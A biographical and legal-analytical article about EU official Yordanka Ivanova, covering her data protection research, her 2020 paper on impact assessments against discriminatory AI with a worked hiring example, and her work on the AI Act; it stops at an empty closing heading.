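# Yordanka Ivanova: from data protection law to the European AI Office

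## Legal practice, research and first years at the Commission

Yordanka Ivanova is a lawyer at the European Commission. She was on the team that drafted the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, and by April 2025 she headed the sector of the European AI Office responsible for legal oversight of the Act's implementation. In 2020, before the proposal existed, a researcher of the same name at universities in Brussels and Sofia was writing about data protection law and algorithms. They are very probably the same person. If so, she has worked on two of the main EU laws that bear on AI, having studied and practised data protection law before she helped to write the AI Act.

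Officials of Ivanova's rank draft and negotiate legislation but rarely defend it in public, and little is published about them. The record on her consists mostly of one-paragraph conference biographies, which describe largely the same career but give different dates.

### The institutions and the laws

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes EU laws and oversees their application. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers of the member states, amend and adopt the proposals. Commission staff work in departments called directorates-general (DGs). Ivanova works in the DG for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT or DG CONNECT), which handles digital policy and includes the AI Office. Most of her biographies give her title as legal and policy officer, a post below management level. A head of sector leads a team within a unit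 and answers to the head of that unit.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. It has applied since 25 May 2018 (Silveira and Froufe, 2018, *From the Internal Market to the citizenship of rights*). Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Several organisations can be joint controllers, who must agree on who is responsible for what, according to *Data controller or data processor*, a guide from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. Article 35 requires the controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

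The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. It applies to AI systems whether or not they handle personal data, and its rules become stricter as the risk rises. Article 5 bans some practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, data quality and human oversight, among others, before they go on the market. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or model and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses a system professionally. Some of this would be familiar to a data protection lawyer, because data protection law also makes organisations look for risks to people's rights before any harm occurs.

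### The speaker biographies

Only one account gives dates for Ivanova's early career. According to the International Institute of Communications' *Yordanka Ivanova*, a profile from a membership body that hosts debates on communications policy, she started at the Commission in 2011 and has worked in DG CNECT since 2017 on the proposal for an AI regulation. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* gives the same years in nearly the same words, so it should not count as confirmation. Both appear to be copies of one text, probably a biography that Ivanova or her office sent to event organisers.

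Other versions of the Institute's profile are in circulation. OpenForum Europe's *Yordanka Ivanova*, from a 2024 summit, shares whole phrases with it, including a misprint that puts her in the unit for "Artificial Intelligence Police Development and Coordination" instead of "Policy". The OpenForum version omits the years 2011 and 2017, which may only reflect the usual shortening of biographies by organisers. Both dates therefore rest on the Institute's profile alone, and its own date is unknown.

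The Institute and the Forum place the rest of her experience "outside the Commission". She worked as a researcher and, as an attorney, advised companies on EU regulation in data protection, consumer protection, digital services, financial services, cybersecurity and copyright. The OECD's *Yordanka Ivanova* lists the same six fields in the same order, but places this work "before joining the Commission". The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, and Ivanova sits on its expert groups on AI incidents and on AI risk and accountability.

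"Outside" doesn't specify a time, so she could have practised law before 2011, during a break from the Commission, or alongside a post there. "Before joining" excludes anything after she arrived. Read literally and together, the profiles would place all her research and legal practice before 2011. Nothing in the profiles contradicts that reading, but the publications of 2020 raise a problem for it.

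The biographies don't name her firm or clients, or give the years she practised. In the fields they list, a company doing business online has to follow several sets of EU rules at once, so she probably gave general regulatory advice, with data protection as one part of it. There is no sign that she argued cases in court.

Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP), an annual conference in Brussels, has published two further profiles. One, published after the adoption of the AI Act, covers only her later work. The other, *Yordanka Ivanova*, describes a "Senior Policy Expert" with long experience in telecoms and media and gives her country as Italy. None of the other biographies has that title, specialism or country. The profile may contain careless errors or mix up two people, so it is too doubtful to use for her early career.

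### The researcher of the same name

Ivanova's affiliations as a researcher are easier to document. *The Data Protection Impact Assessment as a Tool to Enforce Non-Discriminatory AI* (Ivanova, 2020), a paper on discrimination by AI systems, is available on SSRN, an online repository of working papers, which gives 1 February 2020 as the date of writing. Her listed affiliations are Vrije Universiteit Brussel, a Dutch-language university in Brussels, and Sofia University "St. Kliment Ohridski". The same two universities are listed for her chapter on the concept of the controller in *Personal Data Protection and Legal Developments in the European Union* (Tzanou, 2020), a collection on the GDPR. A third piece appeared in December 2020 in CPDP's *Data Protection and Privacy, Volume 13* (2020), whose contents list gives only the Brussels university. None of the three lists the Commission as an affiliation.

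According to the notes on contributors in Tzanou's book, Ivanova was affiliated with the two universities as a joint PhD candidate, with a thesis on the GDPR and its interaction with big data and artificial intelligence. She had also taken an LLM, a postgraduate law degree, in EU law at Leiden University in the Netherlands.

It is unknown whether she completed the doctorate. Web searches show no finished thesis or award, though a thesis can be in a university register that search engines do not reach. Her biographies use "Ms Ivanova" or her first name, whereas Lexxion's *Tatjana Evas*, a profile of a colleague in the same unit, begins with "Dr." This is only slight evidence that she did not finish, because many people with doctorates omit the title. She presumably has a first law degree, given her LLM and her work as an attorney, but neither the university nor the year is available.

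Yordanka Ivanova is a common name in Bulgaria, and the official's biographies don't mention the scholar's papers, her thesis or either university. It is therefore an inference that the two are the same woman, and the best evidence for it is the contributor note in Tzanou. According to the note, the scholar had worked for four years as a policy officer at the Commission, in DG ECHO, and was now an attorney in Bulgaria working on EU regulation. Her listed areas were data protection and other fundamental rights, the digital single market, e-commerce, intellectual property, financial services and money laundering.

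The scholar's areas of practice closely match the official's. Data protection and financial services are on both lists. Copyright is a branch of intellectual property, and advice on e-commerce would normally include consumer protection and digital services. Only money laundering on the scholar's list and cybersecurity on the official's have no obvious counterpart. Two lawyers called Yordanka Ivanova could both have worked at the Commission, advised on much the same parts of EU law, done research and turned to AI within a few years of each other, but that would be a remarkable coincidence. The main reason to doubt that they are the same person is that DG ECHO is absent from the official's biographies and DG CNECT from the scholar's note.

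DG ECHO is also an unexpected place for a technology lawyer to begin. The European Commission describes it in its annual report for 2013 as the Directorate-General for Humanitarian Aid and Civil Protection. If the identification is right and she began there in 2011, her first years as an official did not involve digital regulation, and she may have come to data protection only after leaving.

### Fitting the dates together

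The contributor note helps identify her but complicates the chronology. It places her in legal practice around 2020, nine years after her supposed start at the Commission and three years after her supposed arrival in DG CNECT. Four sequences of events are worth considering. The year 2015 in the table is an estimate that adds four years at DG ECHO to the 2011 start, because the note gives the length of that job but no dates.

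| Possible sequence | International Institute of Communications: Commission from 2011, DG CNECT from 2017 | OECD: research and practice before joining | Tzanou: attorney and PhD candidate around 2020, after four years at DG ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and practice entirely before 2011 | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Commission 2011 to about 2015, then practice, then DG CNECT from 2017 | Fits | Fits if "joining" means her return | Fits only if the note was out of date |
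| Commission 2011 to about 2015, then practice until about 2020, then DG CNECT | Fits for 2011, not for 2017 | Fits if "joining" means her return | Fits |
| DG CNECT from 2017, with research and practice alongside | Fits | Does not fit | Fits only if the note left out her main job |

No sequence fits every source exactly. The one that best fits them is that Ivanova worked at the Commission, left to practise law, and later returned to her present job there. This would explain how two biographers could in good faith describe the same legal work as "outside" and "before joining". The year of her return is harder to establish.

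Ivanova's contributor note in Tzanou's book is evidence against a return in 2017, though not decisive, because authors sometimes forget to revise such notes. The note uses the word "currently", and it was probably not more than two years out of date when the hardback came out on 12 June 2020. Ivanova was still working on her chapter in 2019, since it cites research from that year, and another contributor's note mentions a graduation in May 2019 and two jobs since.

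According to the Institute's profile, she began working on the Commission's proposal for an AI regulation in 2017, but the Commission did not publish that proposal until April 2021. She could have joined DG CNECT in 2017 to work on something else, and the biography could later have combined the two. The year could also be a mistake that was repeated through copying. Speaker biographies do become outdated. In a later version of the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, the heading places her in the AI Office, while the text underneath still describes the negotiations on the Act as ongoing.

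Ivanova seems more likely to have combined her Commission job with research than with legal practice. Officials can write a thesis in their own time, but advising companies on EU digital rules while working in the department that prepares those rules would be an obvious conflict of interest, and there is no evidence that she did so. She might have remained a member of the bar without taking clients, and described herself as an attorney on that basis.

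It is therefore unclear whether Ivanova was a practising lawyer outside the EU institutions or an official in the department that would soon propose the AI Act when she wrote the 2020 papers. She signed them as a university researcher, and nothing in them gives reason to attribute their arguments to the Commission.

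## The 2020 papers on data protection and algorithms

No article of the GDPR deals specifically with discrimination by algorithms. In *The Data Protection Impact Assessment as a Tool to Enforce Non-Discriminatory AI*, Ivanova argued that the regulation may still provide an effective and legally binding way to prevent it through the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), in which the controller assesses risky processing before it begins.

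EU law already prohibited much of this discrimination. Rejecting applicants because they are women is direct discrimination. An apparently neutral rule can discriminate indirectly if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Software that marks down career breaks could have this effect on women, who take more career breaks than men, even if it never receives information about applicants' sex.

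*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), an article written some years before it was posted, argues that the prohibition is hard to enforce. A rejected applicant knows her own result but not everyone else's, so she may never suspect discrimination. A DPIA gives the task of checking for discrimination to the organisation that holds the data, before anyone has lost a job. Besides Ivanova, the article credits Goodman, Hacker, and Kaminski and Malgieri with seeing this potential.

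Ivanova's paper is on pages 3 to 24 of the proceedings of the Annual Privacy Forum. The call for papers, *APF 2020*, lists the organisers as ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), a Lisbon university and DG CONNECT, the department where she now works. The call invited original papers in general, so her contribution does not show that she worked at DG CONNECT at the time.

### What Article 35 requires

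Article 35(3) always requires a DPIA in three cases: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions about them, large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. National authorities also publish their own lists of further cases. These requirements are fragmented, according to *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act*, an analysis of guidelines from all 27 member states and three other European countries. A system outside the three cases may need a DPIA in one country but not in another.

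Article 35(7) sets the minimum content:

1. a description of the processing and its purposes;
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
3. an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
4. the measures that the controller plans to take against those risks.

The controller must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and where appropriate seek the views of the people concerned. It must review the assessment when the risk changes. If a high risk remains that it cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead, under Article 36. The authority has up to eight weeks to reply, or fourteen in complex cases, and can prohibit the processing. A company that skips a compulsory DPIA risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers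 make the mechanism "legally binding", unlike the voluntary ethics guidelines for AI that were common in 2020.

Ivanova's thesis also depends on what "rights and freedoms" means. If the phrase covered only privacy, a controller could complete a faultless DPIA for a system that discriminates. The Future of Privacy Forum (2018), a think tank, pointed out that the European regulators' guidance refers primarily to data protection and privacy but adds that other fundamental rights may be involved, including the prohibition of discrimination.

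The drafting history gives her reading less support. Edwards and Veale recalled in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) that early drafts of the GDPR would have made a DPIA mandatory wherever processing risked embedding or reinforcing discrimination. The legislators moved that language to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which guide interpretation but do not create duties by themselves. So a risk of discrimination does not expressly trigger a DPIA, though it can still count in one required for another reason, and Article 1 of the GDPR states the protection of fundamental rights in general as an aim. Ivanova's reading seems sound for systems that make important decisions about individuals, which fall under Article 35(3) anyway. It is weaker for systems whose only obvious risk is discrimination.

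### A method for assessing discrimination

A controller that accepts all this still has to know how to look for discrimination, and the general guidance offered little help. Kasirzadeh and Clifford (2021), in *Fairness and Data Protection Impact Assessments*, found that the documents data protection authorities had issued on DPIAs rarely mention the GDPR's principle of fairness. The principle is missing from the European regulators' main guidance on DPIAs, the French authority's methodology and the British authority's template.

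Ivanova proposed to fill this gap with a specialised framework for carrying out a DPIA. She drew on regulators' guidelines, the general literature on impact assessments, and research into algorithmic fairness, a field that tries to define mathematically what it means for a system to treat groups equally. According to her abstract, the controller carries out the assessment *ex ante*, before the harm occurs. The abstract does not set out the sources of bias, the measures of fairness or the safeguards. Other guidance shows what such assessments usually cover, but her paper may not cover the same things.

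Ivanova's own university had a procedural model. In *Data protection impact assessment in the European Union*, Kloza, Calvi and colleagues (2020) developed a report template around an eleven-step process. Assessors act on the controller's behalf.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU institutions, including the Commission, has since issued them guidance that covers the sources of bias (EDPS, 2025). These institutions follow a separate regulation with much the same principles. According to CADE's summary, *The European Data Protection Supervisor issues guidance on managing AI risks*, discriminatory results can come from poor or unrepresentative training data, from choices in the design of the algorithm, and from people who misread its output. The suggested controls include dataset audits, representative sampling, techniques for reducing bias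 and statistical validation. An institution that buys a system should begin evaluating the risks when it invites tenders, because otherwise it may end up with a product that cannot meet the rules.

Controllers have a legal duty to carry out DPIAs, but they can choose their own method as long as it meets the regulators' criteria, as PANELFIT's *Is there a standardized method for carrying out a DPIA* explains. Ivanova's framework would therefore be optional unless an authority required it.

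Kaminski and Malgieri (2019), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, also wanted a model assessment, but for a somewhat different purpose. They saw the DPIA as a link between individual rights and the oversight of whole systems, and wanted controllers to use it to explain an algorithm at several levels. Ivanova was concerned with whether the algorithm should run in that form at all. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, includes Ivanova's paper in its online collection on algorithmic impact assessment, and hiring is an obvious area in which to test the idea.

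### An illustration: shortlisting job applicants

Suppose an employer wants to use software to shortlist applicants. In a trial on old applications from 100 men and 100 women, the software shortlists 60 of the men and 30 of the women. The employer has to run this trial before using the software for a real vacancy, or the DPIA would only record harm it was meant to prevent.

A DPIA is almost certainly compulsory here, because the software systematically evaluates people and its results decide who can get a job. The employer is a controller. The vendor may be a processor, or a joint controller if it also uses the data for its own purposes. Their roles matter because the vendor knows how it trained the model and the employer knows what the job involves. In her chapter for Tzanou's collection, Ivanova proposed a "value chain" method for dividing responsibilities among joint controllers, which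 she considered more effective than the existing approach.

The description of the processing would cover the data the software uses, the past decisions it learned from, and staff's power to overrule it. If the software learned from the careers of earlier employees, the employer should ask who used to get hired and promoted. For the necessity test, the employer would ask whether a simpler method, such as a work sample, could find suitable people with less personal data.

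The selection rates are 60% for men and 30% for women, so a woman's chance of reaching the shortlist is half a man's. If men and women had the same probability of selection, the probability of a gap this large would be about 1 in 50,000 under a standard statistical test, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Under a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact, and here the ratio is one half. EU law has no equivalent threshold. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, lists unclear thresholds and the use of statistical evidence in court among the open challenges.

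The rates don't show whether the software treats equally qualified men and women alike. If it picks only qualified people, both situations in the table produce the same shortlist.

| Qualified applicants | Qualified men shortlisted | Qualified women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| 80 men, 40 women | 60 of 80 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| 60 men, 60 women | 60 of 60 (100%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

If 80 men and 40 women are qualified, the software finds the same share of qualified people in each group. If 60 of each are qualified, it finds all the qualified men but only half the qualified women. An employer that looked only at the selection rates could not tell which was the case.

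It also can't equalise every measure at once. If 80 men and 40 women are qualified and the employer shortlists 45 of each, the selection rates match, but at most 56% of the qualified men get through and at least five of the shortlisted women are unqualified. Which measure should take priority is partly a legal question and partly a moral one.

Another problem is how "qualified" is defined. If it means "rated highly by former managers" and those managers underrated women, the 75% in both columns looks fair but repeats their bias. Under the law on indirect discrimination, the employer would have to show that the criterion itself serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary for it, not just that the software matches the criterion well.

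The employer could look for the cause by rerunning the same applications without the information on career breaks. If the gap shrinks, that information is probably part of the problem, and the employer could drop it or find a better indicator of experience. It could also retrain the software on more representative data, have staff review rejected applications, and check the rates after every round of hiring. If the risk is still high after these steps, the employer must consult the authority or give up the plan.

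### Objections to the DPIA as a remedy

Even an honest employer would find this difficult, and Kasirzadeh and Clifford reached a similar conclusion about DPIAs in general. They argued that some technical problems limit the value of a DPIA even when the controller is willing, and that the meaning of fairness changes with the context. They also stressed how much the controller itself decides what is fair. In the recruitment example, the employer defines "qualified", chooses the measure of fairness and decides how large a gap to tolerate, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

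Outsiders may never see those choices, because the GDPR does not require controllers to publish their DPIAs, although the regulators encourage them to release at least a summary. Human Rights Research warns that treating the DPIA as a mere data protection checklist can easily miss discriminatory outcomes. The chapter *Fairness and Accountability for AI* adds that organisations sometimes use technical complexity as a pretext to withhold information about their practices.

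The authorities can demand to see a DPIA, but Ljungholm (2026) argues that they lack the technical training and resources to verify how complex algorithms work. He calls for authorities that are equipped to carry out technical audits. This is probably the most serious difficulty for Ivanova's thesis, which treats the DPIA as a means of enforcement, because a DPIA that nobody competent checks is closer to an assurance from the organisation that wrote it.

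Ivanova does not address these objections in her abstract. Her closest reply is in her chapter for Tzanou, where she suggested that the GDPR's principle of accountability arguably includes obligations of result (duties to achieve an outcome) as well as obligations of means (duties to make a proper effort). If that is right, a completed form would not protect an employer whose software went on to discriminate. A DPIA that recorded the 60% and 30% rates could even become evidence against an employer that then did nothing. That risk might persuade a less scrupulous employer not to calculate the rates.

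Testing for bias also requires data about the groups concerned, and Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of some of this data. In a discussion summarised by the Brussels Privacy Hub, a speaker noted that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open list of discrimination grounds, whereas the GDPR's list of sensitive data is closed and leaves out gender. The employer in the example therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis to compare men with women.

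Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are on the closed list. To compare applicants by ethnic origin, an employer would need one of the exceptions in Article 9. Explicit consent is an awkward choice because the employer asking for it also decides who gets the job. Applicants who refuse may also differ from those who agree, which would distort the results. Employers may well test only for the discrimination that is easiest to measure. The AI Act later created a limited exception for bias testing in high-risk systems, so EU legislators evidently thought the existing rules left a gap.

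Finally, the GDPR covers only personal data. This makes little difference in the recruitment example, since job applications contain personal data. But a retailer could use only anonymous statistics to decide which neighbourhoods get same-day delivery, and exclude those where a minority lives. The GDPR would then not require a DPIA, so a better assessment method would not help.

Official templates have meanwhile become more detailed. The EDPB's explainer (2026) for its draft DPIA template has headings for effects on people's rights under both proportionality and risk. *Comments on the EDPB DPIA Template* (2026), a reply to the public consultation, still asked for a separate field on the lawfulness of the processing, which Article 5(1)(a) requires.

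### Data protection as a fundamental right

*The Role of the EU Fundamental Right to Data Protection* (Ivanova, 2020), the other 2020 paper, is also about algorithms and big data but concerns a higher level of law. It is chapter 6 of the CPDP volume, which grew out of the January 2020 conference. Neither the contents list nor a bibliographic index includes an abstract for the chapter, and the title does not indicate her conclusion.

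Article 8 of the Charter gives everyone the right to the protection of their personal data, which others may process only fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another legitimate basis in law. People can see the data held on them and have errors corrected, and an independent authority must supervise compliance. The GDPR binds companies and public bodies, but the Charter, which has the same legal rank as the EU treaties, also binds the EU legislators. In 2014 the Court of Justice annulled a directive on the retention of telephone and internet data because it breached Article 8 and the right to private life. An account of what the right to data protection is for could therefore affect which laws on algorithms the EU may pass.

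Legal scholars disagree about how far the right reaches. In an article on big data and AI, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt propose a "right to reasonable inferences" and criticize the Court for limiting data protection law largely to the data that go into a process. They say that people have little control over the conclusions algorithms draw about them, and that the Court has made clear that the law is not meant to ensure accurate decisions.

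That would also be a problem for the DPIA paper, because a score based on an applicant's CV can be unfair even when every line of the CV is correct and lawfully obtained. In that paper, Ivanova counts non-discrimination among the key rights that the GDPR aims to safeguard, which implies a broader view of data protection.

Ivanova (2019) had made a similar argument in *Can EU Data Protection Legislation Help to Counter 'Fake News'*, a conference paper with the same two university affiliations. The paper argued that data protection law could address the root causes of false news online, including the misuse of personal data to manipulate people's opinions. She expected the law to also support free expression, non-discrimination and the right to vote. She wrote that privacy was "by no means a magical solution", and her claim depended on proper enforcement. She relied on the GDPR as it stood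 and a draft regulation on electronic communications that was already before the legislators.

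## Drafting and negotiating the AI Act, 2017 to 2024

Ivanova researched what existing law could do about discriminatory algorithms, and as an official in DG CNECT's unit for AI policy development and coordination, she helped to write the AI Act. She worked on the Commission's proposal of April 2021 and then followed the negotiations with Parliament and the Council. An OECD event profile written during the negotiations describes her as "one of the team members", and OpenForum Europe describes her as a member of the legal team, but neither describes her as having a leading role.

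### Working on the proposal "since 2017"

The year 2017, which the International Institute of Communications and the European Internet Forum give for the start of her work on the proposal, is too early if taken literally. Ivanova (2022), in *The EU approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides dated 17 May, herself begins the history of the Commission's AI policy in 2018:

- April 2018: the European strategy on AI
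- December 2018: a first coordinated plan with the member states
- 2019: ethics guidelines from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group
- February 2020: a White Paper, followed by a public consultation
- April 2021: the proposal for a regulation

The documents of 2018 and 2019 dealt mostly with investment, coordination and voluntary ethics guidelines. Only the White Paper set out in any detail what binding rules for high-risk AI might contain. Ursula von der Leyen had promised legislation on AI in July 2019, before she took office as Commission president, so officials may have started work a few months before the White Paper, but that still leaves a gap of about two years.

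The EU was already working on AI policy in 2017, though. In February, Parliament asked the Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics, and in October the EU's heads of government asked the Commission for a European approach to AI by early 2018. If Ivanova was in DG CNECT by then, she could have helped to prepare the 2018 strategy, and whoever wrote the biography could have described the whole period as work on the AI Act, its best-known product.

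If the year is instead a mistake and she returned to the Commission only in 2020, she would still have arrived in time for most of the drafting. She certainly took part in the proposal, although the year she began is uncertain.

### What the drafting team did

A major Commission proposal starts with an impact assessment, in which officials set out the problem, compare ways of dealing with it and estimate the costs. For the AI Act, they had 1,215 responses to the White Paper consultation to consider. They compared four main options, from a voluntary label to binding rules for every AI system, and chose binding rules for high-risk systems with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

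The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of these assessments, gave the first version a negative opinion. It approved a substantially revised version in March 2021, according to the proposal's explanatory memorandum. The proposal came out a month later, so the team presumably wrote much of the legal text while still revising the assessment.

Legal officers turn the chosen option into articles, recitals and annexes. They have to write definitions that determine who has which duties, and fit the text to existing law. Many of the AI Act's mechanisms, including conformity assessment and the CE mark, come from EU product safety law, and its rules on data had to work alongside the GDPR. Other departments then comment on the draft, and the Commission's Legal Service checks it. The departments for justice and for home affairs, for example, both have an obvious interest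 in facial recognition by the police. The commissioners adopt the final version together, and it carries no officials' names.

The biography of one colleague, Tatjana Evas, is more specific. According to Lexxion, she primarily oversaw technical requirements, standardisation, conformity assessment, market surveillance and cybersecurity. Her list leaves out the prohibitions, fundamental rights and data protection. Those areas would fit Ivanova's background, but other lawyers also worked on the proposal, and no known source connects Ivanova with any particular article.

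### The negotiations

After April 2021 the Commission no longer controlled the text. Parliament and the Council each prepared amendments, then met the Commission in three-way negotiations called trilogues. An official at Ivanova's level who follows such negotiations usually explains the proposal to national experts and parliamentary staff, suggests compromise wording, and checks that a change to one article does not undermine another. The Commission has some leverage because the Council needs unanimity to accept an amendment that the Commission opposes, but senior officials and commissioners decide when to use that leverage.

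The Council settled its amendments in late 2022 and Parliament's two lead committees agreed theirs on 11 May 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023). The Brussels news service Agence Europe pointed out that the Commission's proposal had not covered foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. A paper in the register of the Council of the EU contrasts the Council's proposed Article 4b, on general-purpose systems that might be built into high-risk ones, with Parliament's proposed Article 28b, which set requirements for the foundation models themselves.

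The negotiators reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023, according to data.europa.eu's *Deep dive artificial intelligence and data ecosystems regulatory approach*. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May. The final text has a chapter on general-purpose AI models that was not in the proposal. Ivanova's team drafted the proposal and then spent three years working on a text that others were changing, so accounts that credit the team with drafting "the AI Act" slightly overstate its role.

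### The DPIA paper and the Act compared

The Act pursues some of the same aims as Ivanova's 2020 paper on the DPIA, but by different means.

| | DPIA under the GDPR | Proposal of 2021 | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks for risks | The controller | Mainly the provider | Mainly the provider, and some deployers |
| When | Before the processing | Before the system goes on the market, then throughout its life | The same, and before first use for those deployers |
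| What is covered | Risky processing of personal data | High-risk AI systems, with or without personal data | The same, with a revised list |
| Examining data for bias | Not mentioned expressly | Compulsory for the provider | Compulsory, with measures against any bias found |
| Sensitive data for bias testing | Only under a GDPR exception | Allowed for providers of high-risk systems if strictly necessary | Allowed on stricter conditions |

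The proposal matched Ivanova's position most clearly on timing. She wanted the controller to look for discrimination before anyone suffered it, and the proposal required providers to manage risks and examine their data for possible biases before selling a high-risk system. The negotiators made the link to discrimination more explicit by changing "possible biases" in Article 10 to biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law.

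Ivanova's slides list eight duties for providers of high-risk systems under the proposal and four for users, the proposal's word for deployers. Providers' duties included drawing up technical documentation, putting the system through a conformity assessment and monitoring it after sale. Users mainly had to follow the instructions, oversee the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. A fifth point on the slide is that users' existing obligations, for example under the GDPR, continue to apply.

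In the earlier example of software that shortlists job applicants, the vendor would be the provider and the employer the deployer. This division has an advantage over a DPIA because the vendor can correct the model for all its customers at once. A weakness is that the vendor cannot know how each employer will define a good candidate or how often the employer's staff will overrule the software.

Parliament tried to close that gap. Its 2023 text would have required almost all deployers of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The final Article 27 applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers, even though recruitment software is high-risk.

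For that employer, the DPIA is still the main compulsory assessment of its own use of the software. Article 26(9) requires deployers to use the provider's information when they carry one out, and Article 29(6) of the 2021 proposal contained a similar rule. This is the part of the law that most closely resembles the paper. The proposal treated the DPIA as a continuing duty that the new rules would support, but it did not adopt the special method for finding discrimination that Ivanova had suggested.

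Where Article 27 applies, the deployer has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system may affect, what harm they risk, who will oversee the system and what it will do if harm occurs. The deployer can build on an existing DPIA. It must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results, which the GDPR does not normally require for a DPIA. This partly answers the objection that nobody checks a DPIA, provided the authority has enough staff to read the results.

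Article 10(5) eases the GDPR's restrictions on using sensitive data to test for bias. The proposal let providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as pseudonymisation. The 2024 version allows this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The provider must also delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and may not pass the data on to others. The exception was for providers, so an employer running its own test could not rely on it. A deal reached in 2026 extends the exception to systems that are not high-risk, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

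In her paper, Ivanova thought that the GDPR might already provide an effective remedy. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes existing legislation as insufficient for the specific challenges of AI, and gives unfair hiring decisions as an example. The two views are compatible, since the GDPR could work well for some systems and not cover others.

This comparison suggests at most that she was already familiar with the problem when she came to the drafting. It is not evidence that her paper influenced the Act. The High-Level Expert Group had recommended fundamental rights impact assessments in April 2019, ten months before the date on her paper. The White Paper, which discussed training data and discrimination, came out in the same month her paper is dated, so officials must have been writing it while she was writing hers. Her own team's proposal left out the duty in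 the Act that most resembles a data protection impact assessment, and Parliament added it later.

### The Council of Europe and the OECD

During the trilogues, Ivanova also worked on an international treaty. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, was negotiating a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Commission negotiated for the EU. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report by the Berlin think tank GPPi, found that the Commission and the United States dominated the discussions, and that the EU needed to make sure the convention would not conflict with the AI Act. Detailed knowledge of the Act's text would have been useful for that.

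The official participant lists of the committee that drafted the treaty confirm her involvement. The list for the January meeting includes her, her head of unit, his deputy and a head of sector, along with colleagues from the justice department and the Legal Service (Council of Europe, 2023). The April list includes her with much the same colleagues (Council of Europe, 2023). The December list misspells her surname as "Ivananova" (Council of Europe, 2023). The *List of Participants* for the meeting of 11 to 14 March, at which the committee finished the draft, spells her name correctly but also has a "Spolanka Ivananova" with the same job title directly below it, which is probably a duplicate entry (Council of Europe, 2024).

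The December meeting ran from the 5th to the 8th. The trilogue that produced the agreement on the AI Act began on the 6th, the date announced in Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*. Ivanova and her head of unit, who had worked on the Act for years, were therefore listed for another negotiation in the same week. They may have divided the week or joined one of the meetings remotely. The list is good evidence that they belonged to the delegation, but weak evidence that they attended on a given day, and it does not show what Ivanova said there.

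When the EU signed the convention, EUbusiness reported that the EU planned to implement it through the AI Act and, where needed, other EU laws. The Act would therefore remain the main source of detailed duties for companies in the EU.

Ivanova also joined the OECD's expert groups on AI incidents and on AI risk and accountability, but the OECD does not specify when. Both subjects overlap with the Act, which requires providers to manage risks and report serious incidents. If the OECD and the EU defined an incident differently, a company might have to keep two sets of records for the same event. The Act's final definition of an AI system already closely follows the one the OECD adopted in November 2023. It is unclear what Ivanova contributed to either group or to that definition.

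### Public statements before adoption

Ivanova spoke about the proposal in public, but no press or conference report from before the Act's adoption is known to attribute a specific remark to her. *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page from the Dublin think tank IIEA, announces an address by her on the thinking behind the proposal and the latest debates, but does not quote her.

Ivanova's slides of May 2022 are on a Commission website for public buyers. In them she presented the proposal as "innovation-friendly" legislation that intervenes "only where strictly needed", which was the Commission's standard case for it. She listed the high-risk areas briefly, except for the entry on systems that public authorities use to decide who gets welfare benefits, which she set out in full, probably for a public-sector audience. She also mentioned an expert group that the proposal did not provide for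 but that the Commission intended to set up when the law took effect. The negotiators later wrote two such bodies into the Act, an advisory forum and a scientific panel of independent experts.

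## Legal oversight at the AI Office, 2024 to 2026

The Commission was already preparing to apply the AI Act while Parliament and the Council were completing it. A 2024 biography from CPDP describes Ivanova as "actively involved" in those preparations and in setting up the European AI Office. It is the only known source for her part in creating the Office, and it does not specify what she did.

### The AI Office and her unit

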